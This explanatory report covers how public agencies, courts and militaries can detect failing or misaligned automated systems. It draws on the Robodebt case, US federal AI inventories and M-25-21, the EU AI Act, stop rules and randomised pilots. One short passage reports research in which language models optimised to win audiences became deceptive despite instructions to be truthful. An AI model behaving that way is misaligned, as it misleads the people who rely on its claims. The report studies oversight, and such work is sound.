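# Catching misaligned AI in government agencies, courts and militaries that face no competition

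## Why a failing AI system can survive in a public monopoly

Government agencies, courts and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler automation to pick tax returns for audit, check benefit claims, estimate whether defendants will return for trial and sort intelligence reports. US federal agencies alone had reported more than 3,600 uses of AI by spring 2026, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Most of these bodies are monopolies. A taxpayer who thinks her assessment is wrong cannot take her return to another tax office, and a defendant cannot choose a court with better software. A business that serves people badly may lose them to a rival, but a public monopoly keeps them, and usually its budget, whether or not its systems work.

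A *misaligned deployment* is an AI or automated system in use that in practice pursues something other than the lawful purpose for which an organisation adopted it. Whether a deployment is misaligned depends on how the system affects people's cases and what the law requires, not on what its designers intended or whether managers are satisfied. For example, a benefits office exists to pay each claimant what the statute provides. If its software recovers as much money as it can, whether or not the money is owed, the deployment is misaligned even if the office is pleased with the amount recovered.

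### Random error, misdirection and unlawful aims

Many wrong decisions have nothing to do with misalignment. Suppose a scanner misreads digits on paper forms, so that some claimants receive a little too much and others a little too little. The mistakes matter to those people, but they have no consistent direction, and the system still aims to pay the right amount. An office can estimate the rate of these random errors, decide how much error it will tolerate and buy a better scanner.

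A system can also depart from its agency's aim. A tax authority that wants to recover the largest unpaid sums might train a model on past audits that closed quickly with an adjustment. The model would then favour simple returns with small mistakes, while the authority's leaders still believed it was targeting serious evasion. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a hypothetical city platform that sends more police patrols to districts with more recorded incidents. The extra patrols record more incidents, which reinforce the platform's predictions. No official chose this pattern, though no single decision looks clearly wrong.

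Sometimes, though, the system does what the agency wants, but that aim is unlawful or harmful. Santoro argues that many troubling outcomes come from systems that operate exactly as designed, so a human reviewer at the end of the process is checking the effects of earlier choices of objective and data. A deployment is misaligned if its aim is unlawful, but if the aim is harmful and a legislature has validly enacted it, the problem is the statute, which voters and legislators have to address. The distinction can be unclear because statutes often give an agency several goals, such as paying promptly and preventing fraud, without specifying how to balance them.

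These differences affect who can do the checking. Managers benefit from finding a faulty scanner or learning that their audit model selects the wrong returns. But managers whose own aim is unlawful have a reason to hide the evidence, and if they score the system against that aim, it will pass. An internal quality check can therefore work well for years on the first two problems and be useless for the third.

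### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation's service gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. *Competitive feedback* is the signal and pressure an organisation gets when the people it serves can leave for a rival.

When a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes accounts, some customers leave, and their departure reveals the failure to the bank before anyone has worked out the cause. If a rival with similar customers and similar fraud freezes fewer accounts, the comparison shows that the problem is avoidable. The lost income also forces the bank to correct the problem, because it will shrink if it doesn't. The customers don't have to understand the software or prove anything. Hirschman added that a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, who warn it by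 leaving early, and inert ones, whose continued business gives it the time and money to recover.

When people cannot switch to another provider (exit), they can only put pressure on an agency by complaining (voice), which takes more effort. A claimant must notice that something is wrong, find out whom to tell, assemble evidence and persist, and the office loses no income by ignoring her. The political scientist James Q. Wilson made a related point in *Bureaucracy* (1989), where he compared a Massachusetts motor-vehicle registry with a McDonald's restaurant. Government agencies cannot lawfully keep their earnings for their members' benefit, cannot freely reallocate staff and money, and must serve goals that others chose for them. So a registry manager neither gains nor loses when the length of the queue changes.

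Exit alone does not fix a failing organisation either, because losing customers puts pressure only on an organisation that needs them. Hirschman's book grew out of the question of why the Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though shippers could send their goods by lorry. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway could do without their fares because it had state funding.

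Companies compete to supply public bodies with software, but they win contracts by satisfying the agency that buys it. Claimants, defendants and taxpayers are not parties to the sale. If an agency judges bids by money recovered, vendors will compete to recover money. Even an agency that wants accurate decisions can reward only the accuracy it can measure, so a system whose errors it cannot detect can still win the contract.

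*The urban right to AI* (2026) presents the argument for leaving AI governance to markets, which is that firms with harmful systems will lose trust and market share. It then explains why this argument is weaker in public space. Residents often cannot opt out, and marginalised communities have little market influence even though they may suffer more of the harm. Proprietary software can also become difficult to audit or replace once it is part of a city's daily routines.

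The agency may also find it hard to switch suppliers. In *Fault Lines* (2026), people working on AI in UK local government said they had few suppliers to choose from. Microsoft had won contracts worth over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the second-largest supplier. Digital leads at several councils complained that vendors were slow to respond to requests for features suited to their work. A council that discovers a fault may therefore be in much the same position with its vendor as residents are with the council.

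### Where failure is easiest to hide

How long a bad system can last depends partly on what its managers can see. Wilson sorted agencies into four types, based on whether managers can observe their staff's daily work and whether they can observe its results. The last column below applies his scheme to automated systems, which he did not discuss.

| Type of agency | Staff's work | Results | Wilson's examples | Where a bad system can hide |
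|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Visible | Visible | Tax collection, retirement pensions | Behind a target that stands in for the lawful result |
| Procedural | Visible | Hidden | Workplace-safety inspection, an army in peacetime | Behind correct procedure |
| Craft | Hidden | Visible | Army engineers, an army at war | In its methods, until a bad result exposes them |
| Coping | Hidden | Hidden | Schools, police patrol | Almost anywhere |

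A failing AI system is hardest to detect in a coping agency. If nobody can tell whether a patrol prevented a crime, they can't tell whether the software that planned the patrol did either. An army changes type between peace and war, which makes military AI hard to test because the results that would expose a bad system arrive only with a war. A court deciding on bail would probably count as procedural. Everyone can read the order, but nobody learns whether a defendant the judge kept in jail would have come back for trial.

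Automation changes one column of this table. A computer can log every input and every decision, which no patrol officer does, so the work becomes easier to observe, but the results don't. An agency that automates may have detailed records of what it decided and still be no better able to tell whether it decided correctly.

Random errors by an AI system may be relatively easy to catch in production agencies, but the visible result of their work is often just a count. A benefits office can report how many debts it raised and how much it collected. The law requires the right amount for each person, and no one can check that without reopening the person's file.

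### What markets miss, and what monopolies hear

Real markets also miss faults, so public bodies should not be measured against an ideal one. Customers leave over faults they can see. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cut emissions properly only under test conditions. The cars drove well, so customers had no reason to switch brands. Engineers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. Hirschman noticed that competition can also fail when every firm in an industry shares a fault. Unhappy customers may move from one firm to another, so that each firm gains about as many as it loses and none notices the dissatisfaction.

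Competition can also cause misalignment. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to win over audiences when selling products, running for election and seeking followers on social media. The models' success came with misaligned behaviour, even when they were explicitly instructed to remain truthful. This may be because competitors gain from whatever their audience rewards, and an audience that cannot check a claim may reward a false one. A tax office has no rivals to beat and so lacks this incentive, which is a modest point in favour of monopoly.

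Public monopolies also get feedback. Voters can remove a government, judges can strike down a decision and journalists can embarrass a minister. These are forms of *substitute feedback*, which is any arrangement that reveals failures, or forces their correction, where people cannot leave. The ordinary democratic forms are slow and coarse. An election combines thousands of questions into one vote, and a court cannot act until somebody has the knowledge and stamina to sue. Evidence can help show whether these forms are nonetheless enough, and an unusually well-documented case comes from Australia.

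### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme, piloted from 2015, through which the Australian government claimed back supposed overpayments from current and former welfare recipients. Commissioner Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of events.

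The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy. For years DHS had compared the income recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, DHS planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. A computer system automatically wrote to each recipient, who had to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not answer or could not explain it, the system calculated a debt by averaging.

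The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. Under benefit law, however, entitlements depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

In an invented example, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, A$26,000 in all, and claims no benefit. She then stops work and draws A$500 a fortnight in benefit for the remaining 13, truthfully declaring no income. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, which simplifies the real rules.

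- Averaged income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.
- Supposed reduction in benefit: 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight.
- Supposed debt: 13 × 450 = A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty.
- Real debt: zero.

Averaging also halves her income in the months when she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so no credit offsets the debt. The debt would have disappeared if her employer had given the exact dates she worked and the system had spread her pay over only those dates, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

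The first warnings about the scheme came in November 2014, before it existed, when DSS obtained advice on the idea, according to the chronology in the LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. The department's in-house lawyers were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and policy advice from the same time included a warning that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, DHS officials told ministers in a written brief that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the brief on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and consider the necessary changes. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the budget package,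 of which Robodebt was the largest part, to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The next warning came in the pilots, when only about 40 per cent of people contacted DHS. Anyone reading that figure could have expected the system to apply averaging to most of the rest. DHS did not properly evaluate the pilots, and in September 2016 it went from a limited release involving around 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week.

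By December 2016 the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. It had also published an account of a young man's suicide. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the responsible minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. As of 27 January 2017, according to the Department of Human Services' own figures, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaged earnings. The royal commission concluded in its overview that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017.

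DHS did pause the scheme, to deal with what it regarded as operational problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. DSS withheld the 2014 advice from his office and instead provided a new in-house opinion that supported averaging but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over but falsely said that DHS had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited his report against critics for the next two years.

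Meanwhile, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, to which recipients could appeal, had set aside a number of the debts, and on 8 March 2017 one of its members found averaging unlawful. DHS did not appeal or change the rule. It recalculated that person's debt and kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised DSS in a draft that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

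Averaging ended because two recipients, Masterton and Amato, sued in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS reduced Masterton's debt to nil, hoping to end her case without a ruling, but also agreed to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions. In September 2019 he advised that averaged pay could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady income. On 19 November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. The court made a declaration to similar effect when Amato's case settled.

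The government later wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts and refunded the A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister quoted the commission's estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million to implement, run and wind back, and had lost A$565 million after savings, which implies savings of roughly A$406 million. After later settlements, SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people were in line for compensation by September 2026, and that the government proposed to make the payments tax-free.

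Individual accountability came even later and was limited. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled DSS colleagues during the preparation of the cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators could not be used in criminal proceedings.

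Robodebt belongs with the systems that serve an agency's unlawful aim. It had ordinary faults too, such as counting some earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names, but DHS could have repaired all of those and still sent out false debts. Lawyers, charities, reporters and tribunal members had all identified the failure by March 2017, so discovering it was only a small part of the problem. Nobody compared the scheme with the old manual reviews, though this would have been easy. The larger problem was that the departments faced no serious consequences for carrying on, and the usual democratic channels imposed none for almost three years. A federal election in May 2019 returned the same government. Holmes wrote of the "ineffectiveness" of the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies in hindering the scheme. The courts did better, but only once a case reached a level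 at which the government could no longer settle the individual's debt and ignore the reasoning.

Robodebt alone cannot show how common this is, although Michigan's unemployment agency and the British Post Office also pursued people for years because of faulty software. Robodebt was also a simple rule with no machine learning, so it is evidence about how institutions treat a failing system, not about how learned models go wrong. Its simplicity probably helped the critics. A lawyer could compare the averaging rule with the statute and see the conflict, and a recipient who still had her payslips could refute the result. Someone flagged by a model that weighs hundreds of factors may have no rule to dispute. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that government make its business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and that it consider empowering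 a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rule might have been enough for Robodebt, but with a learned model, outsiders would also need its decisions and an independent way to find out which were right.

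## Listing the systems and deciding in advance what counts as failure

Outsiders can't ask for a system's decisions unless they know the system exists, and they can't judge those decisions unless someone has settled what a right one looks like. Before any testing starts, an agency therefore has to list the automated systems it runs. For each one, it also has to write down what the system is for, what would show it failing and who will know the *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer in a case, which someone must establish independently of the system. In 2026, some US agencies had done neither of these clerical jobs properly.

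### Knowing which systems are running

US federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest total as 3,611, up 105 per cent from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth at nearly 70 per cent, which implies a higher figure for 2024. Some of the growth came from changes in what agencies counted. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects. The number of agencies listing uses also rose, from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The inventory is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is spreading. It is more useful as a guide to where an auditor or a claimant's lawyer should look, but it has to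 be complete to serve that purpose.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. The Department of Defense does not have to list individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The definition of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) also excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued this memorandum as M-25-21. Under its definition, a very simple statistical model counts as AI, but Robodebt's averaging rule probably would not. An agency that wants to catch the next Robodebt should list every system that makes or shapes decisions about people, whatever technique it uses.

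Other gaps are accidental. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) compiles its inventory by asking the owners of AI systems to declare them once a year. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal powers to investigate the department and report to its head and to Congress, examined the 82 operational uses on the 2024 list. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (USDA OIG, May 2026) says the inspectors could not verify that the list was complete or accurate. They still marked the department as compliant with the duty to have an inventory, because OMB requires agencies only to publish one.

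The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 uses had gone into operation without an authorisation to operate, a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's security risks. Two of the other nine lacked required documents. The inspectors also identified eight uses that seemed likely to affect people's rights, safety or access to services, but the IT office had not performed or documented the reviews needed to determine whether they belonged in the federal category that triggers most checks. The inspectors said this happened because USDA had put adoption ahead of controls.

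The 73 systems made up nearly nine-tenths of the department's declared AI, and they were running before any senior official had formally accepted the risk. Some may still give farmers accurate answers, because an authorisation is a security sign-off and doesn't establish whether a system is accurate. The IT office agreed to all four recommendations. It promised a checklist for every IT purchase by June 2026, a regulation on impact assessments by September, and the remaining fixes by the end of December.

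The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, started further behind. It published no inventories for 2021 to 2024, according to a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, described in MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses. In September the SBA's inspector general found that the list omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Federal contract documents already showed a $300,000 deal with Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot, apparently the same work. If so, anyone who compared the inventory with the agency's contracts would have noticed the omission. Any agency could easily make this comparison, although it will miss free chatbots that staff use without permission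 and AI features that vendors add to existing software.

### What the entries leave out

Even a complete list may be little help in finding failures. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025. The team tallied the structured fields, such as status and developer, then coded the written descriptions using a framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the discretion left to staff. One author did the first coding, and the team settled doubtful cases by discussion. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so their interpretations are less reliable than their counts.

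Only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government appear in the register. About 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use, and 24.4 per cent of entries do not specify their data. When describing results, agencies tended to list benefits they hoped for, such as a lighter workload or a smaller backlog. Many entries list no risks or possible errors, even for tasks like classification where some errors are certain. One listed system identifies employment-insurance cases that a recalculation would not change, presumably so that staff can skip them. If it is wrong about a case, the claimant never gets the correction and nobody notices. A useful entry would include how often staff recalculate some of those cases anyway.

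Das and colleagues studied what agencies wrote, not how the systems perform, and agencies may have better information in internal files. But sometimes the agency lacks that information because a vendor built the system. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local governments in the US, asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score.

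Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Others gave a score but did not describe the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset. Several answered the performance question with business benefits, including a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time, which does not measure whether the reports are correct.

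The forms are voluntary and competitors can read many of them, so vendors have reasons to say little. They may tell a serious buyer more in private, and Kuehnert and colleagues think the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. An agency that needs an error rate will have to require one in the contract or measure it itself.

### From a purpose to a stop rule

Time saved is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the real purpose. Agencies can't avoid all proxies, but a proxy becomes dangerous when it can improve while the purpose suffers. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to find overpayments, and its managers track the number of cases flagged because the computer counts them automatically. They could double that number by lowering the score at which the model flags a claim, without finding any more real overpayments. Money recovered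 has the same flaw, as Robodebt showed, even though it sounds closer to the purpose.

Say the model leads the office to raise 12,000 debts a quarter. Before launch, the office could write:

- Purpose: to recover money that claimants were not entitled to, and no other money.
- Measure: the share of debts that are wrong.
- Ground truth: each quarter, experienced caseworkers take 200 debts at random and recalculate them from payslips and the statute, without seeing the original figure.
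- Threshold: 5 per cent wrong, the error rate when staff picked claims by hand.
- Stop rule: if 17 or more of the 200 debts are wrong, the office suspends the model.

A *stop rule* is a result, fixed in advance, at which an agency must suspend or withdraw a system. This one is set at 17 wrong debts because samples vary by chance. If exactly 5 per cent of all debts are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain 10 wrong debts on average, but often a few more. The probability of finding k of them is C(200, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(200−k), where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k debts from 200. Summing this for k from 17 to 200 gives about 2.4 per cent, so the office would suspend an acceptable system about once every 40 quarters. If the true error rate had doubled to 10 per cent, the office would catch it in about 79 per cent of quarters. Raising the limit to 20 would cut false alarms to about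 0.3 per cent, but the office would catch the doubled error rate only a little more than half the time. A larger sample would improve both figures but take more staff time.

Before it sees any results, the office should decide how many incorrect debts count as failure, because a manager who already knows there were 19 can usually find a reason why 19 is acceptable.

The choice of ground truth matters at least as much. If caseworkers had checked Robodebt's debts by repeating the department's averaging, they would have found almost nothing wrong. The absence of an appeal doesn't show that a debt was correct, and neither does payment, because people pay debts they don't owe.

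This measure covers only the debts the office raised. It misses overpayments the model did not catch and claimants who received too little, so the office would need a second measure for claims the model did not flag. Some systems, such as patrol-planning software, have no ground truth to record, and an honest agency would note that in the system's entry.

### What M-25-21 requires

The US rules require parts of this, but only for *high-impact AI*. Vought defined that as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, sensitive government assets and access to jobs, credit, housing or government services. The memorandum also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including fraud detection in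 government services, bail decisions and the screening of job applicants. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world outcomes, by querying the system or sending the vendor test data if it cannot see the code | What counts as a pass |
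| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, expected benefit compared with the existing process, data quality, effects on rights, costs and dates for reassessment; get comments from an uninvolved reviewer and a signature from whoever accepts the risk | Whether to use numbers or a qualitative argument |
| Ongoing monitoring | Test and periodically review the system for harm and for changes after launch, where feasible | How often, and on how many cases |
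| Training | Train and assess the staff who use the output | The content and the interval |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Who can overrule the system |
| Remedies | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Whether to adapt an existing appeals process |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take account of it | What to change in response |

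Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices or safely stop using the system. They had earlier deadlines to appoint a chief AI officer (60 days), produce a compliance plan (180 days) and update internal policies (270 days). USDA met the first two deadlines but missed the third and the April one.

M-25-21 has a clear rule for stopping AI that lacks required safeguards, but its rule for AI that performs badly is much weaker. Agencies need a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and each agency decides what level that is. Whoever reviews the impact assessment works for the same agency. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot use it to make an agency run a test it skipped.

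A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practical.

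### How the label decides whether anyone checks

M-25-21 requires the seven practices only for high-impact uses, so an agency's most important decision about a system may be how to classify it. FedScoop reported that about 12 per cent of the uses in the 2025 inventory had the high-impact label, compared with roughly 16 per cent under similar labels in 2024. Agencies presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not. Many reasoned that the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

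The Small Business Administration's managers told their inspector general that the pandemic-loan model was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general was right to disagree, because fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs also left chatbots out of the high-impact category.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) made the most detailed case for a narrow reading of "high-impact." Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy. In his view, software that screens résumés is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and can justify the decision from it, because the justification then comes from the official. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, he wrote, the agency must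 treat the use as high-impact. He also told agencies to establish the accuracy of résumé screening through sampling, so a use that isn't classed as high-impact may still be checked.

The office's chief information officer defended the guidance as a correction for "overly cautious" agencies, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed its clarity but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates could avoid the minimum practices even though it clearly affects who gets the job.

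Kupor's distinction is reasonable, but an agency can apply it only if it knows what its reviewers actually do. Monitoring would show this, but it is compulsory only once the agency has decided that the use is high-impact. An agency could log how often reviewers depart from the AI's recommendation and how long they spend on each file. Reviewers who agree every time after ten seconds are probably not reviewing the files. Staff cuts make the problem worse. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that view from a USDA IT official in October. If the reviewer leaves, the reason for the exemption no longer holds. The chief AI officer may reclassify a use at any time, but under M-25-21 a loss of staff does not automatically trigger reclassification.

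There is still a good argument for a narrow category. Many of the 3,600 uses are things like document search, and fully assessing each one would waste scarce staff time. But half a page on a system's purpose, what counts as failure and the ground truth takes little time to write, and agencies could require it for every system, whatever its label.

### Where agencies stood in 2026

The broadest account of compliance is *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which FedScoop contacted 28 agencies just after the April deadline. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use. Homeland Security, Justice,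 Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, including a records-management system at the Environmental Protection Agency and two Microsoft Copilot uses at the Department of Energy. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but they also removed the duty to comply with the requirements for high-impact systems. Agencies issued almost no waivers, and the one FedScoop described was for a document-search tool that the Department of Energy had already classed as not high-impact. Agencies may have little use for waivers while reclassification is easier, since it takes a written note to the chief AI officer and a public summary, with no annual renewal.

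Later evidence comes from single agencies and is not encouraging. At the end of September the SBA still had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, though it accepted all six of its inspector general's recommendations. A Homeland Security directive that took effect the same month lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that such a waiver needs no independent review and never expires. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still apply to high-impact systems. But the officer who decides which checks a system can skip is also responsible, under M-25-21, for promoting AI adoption.

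### The EU's duties for public bodies

The European Union's AI Act makes more of this a legal requirement. A public authority that uses a high-risk system, such as one that assesses eligibility for benefits, must register that use in an EU database. Police, migration and border uses go into a section that the public cannot see. Before first use, the authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. It has to identify who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed, describe the human oversight, and explain what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies a regulator of the results. The Act also requires providers to state accuracy levels in their instructions, which more than half the vendors in the FactSheet study failed to do.

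Under the EU AI Act, a provider can conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. This resembles the "principal basis" test in the American memo M-25-21. The Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile individuals, so it would be harder to exempt a model that scores claimants for fraud. Neither the Act nor M-25-21 requires an agency to set an error rate at which it will stop using a system.

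Most of these duties do not apply yet, because EU lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update for Energy* describes the delay as a chance to comply diligently. The same reform kept the registration requirement, according to Exterro's *Data Privacy Alerts*. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance, so a benefits model already in use could run for over three more years before its agency has to register or assess it.

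## Comparing the system with the old way in a controlled pilot

An agency that has written down its measure and stop rule can use a *controlled pilot* to find out before launch whether a new system does better than the process it would replace. In a controlled pilot, staff handle similar cases with and without the system at the same time, preferably with cases assigned at random. A simple before-and-after comparison is a poor substitute because it can't separate the system's effect from that of other changes. If a benefits office installs a model in January and finds fewer wrong debts in June, the cause may be the model or a clearer claim form introduced in March.

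### The steps in order

1. Run a *shadow test*, in which the system processes real cases but its output has no effect on the people concerned.
2. Assign cases, or the staff who handle them, at random to work with the system or without it.
3. Run both arms of the trial over the same weeks, and keep the old process going until the end.
4. Measure the outcomes chosen in advance. The reviewers who establish ground truth should not know which arm a case came from.
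5. Continue until staff have settled into new habits and the outcomes have had time to arrive.
6. Apply a decision rule written before the first result. For example, the office adopts the model only if wrong debts fall by at least two percentage points, and otherwise keeps the old process.

The shadow test comes first because it is cheap and cannot hurt anyone. Reviewers need to re-examine only the claims on which the caseworker and the system disagree to learn which is right more often. When both give the same yes-or-no answer, they are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 15 per cent of 3,000 claims, reviewers have 450 to re-examine. If the system proves much less accurate than the caseworkers, it does not need a live trial.

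A shadow test can't show what staff will do with the system's output. Officials may ignore good recommendations or accept bad ones, so even an accurate system can fail to improve their decisions. Where a human formally decides, the agency needs to compare decisions made with and without the system, which it can do only in live work. It should still run the system on the unaided cases and record the recommendations without showing them to staff. Otherwise it can't tell whether staff who used the system moved towards its recommendations or would have made the same decisions anyway.

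### When nobody sees the right answer

Some decisions are hard to judge because the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way, which is called the *selective labels* problem. A bail court, for example, learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if it releases him. A judge who detained almost everyone would seem to make almost no mistakes, because the court's records don't show which detentions were needless.

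Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed that random assignment solves much of this problem. Call a defendant "good" if he would return to court and stay out of trouble when released without paying bail, and "bad" if he would not. A judge can make two kinds of mistake, releasing a bad defendant or demanding bail from a good one. Let w be the harm of one needless bail order relative to one wrong release. Then:

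Weighted errors = Pr(bad, released) + w × Pr(good, bail)

The court can observe how many released defendants turn out bad, but not how many people given bail would have been good. Random assignment helps because it gives both arms the same share of good defendants, apart from chance differences. In each arm:

Pr(good, released) + Pr(good, bail) = Pr(good)

Since the total on the right is the same in both arms, any fall in good releases must mean an equal rise in needless bail. So the court can replace the change it cannot see with one it can, with the sign reversed:

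Change in weighted errors = change in Pr(bad, released) − w × change in Pr(good, released)

Here is an invented trial with 1,000 defendants in each arm.

| | Judge alone | Judge with risk score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, bad outcome | 200 | 170 | −30 |
| Released, good outcome | 500 | 480 | −20 |
| Given bail, outcome unknown | 300 | 350 | +50 |

Per 1,000 cases, the score prevented 30 wrong releases but led to 20 more needless bail orders. If the two mistakes are equally bad (w = 1), the change is −30 + 20 = −10, so the score removed 10 errors. If needless bail is twice as bad (w = 2), the change is −30 + 40 = +10, so the score made things worse overall.

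The court still doesn't know how often its judges are wrong. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 bail orders made without the score might have been needless, so the judges working alone made between 200 and 500 errors. With the score they made between 190 and 490. If both kinds of error count equally, the total is 10 lower with the score, whatever the true figures are. This is enough to decide whether judges should use the score, provided someone has set w, the relative weight of the two errors. That should be the court or the legislature, because a statistician has no special authority to say how many needless bail orders one missed court date is worth.

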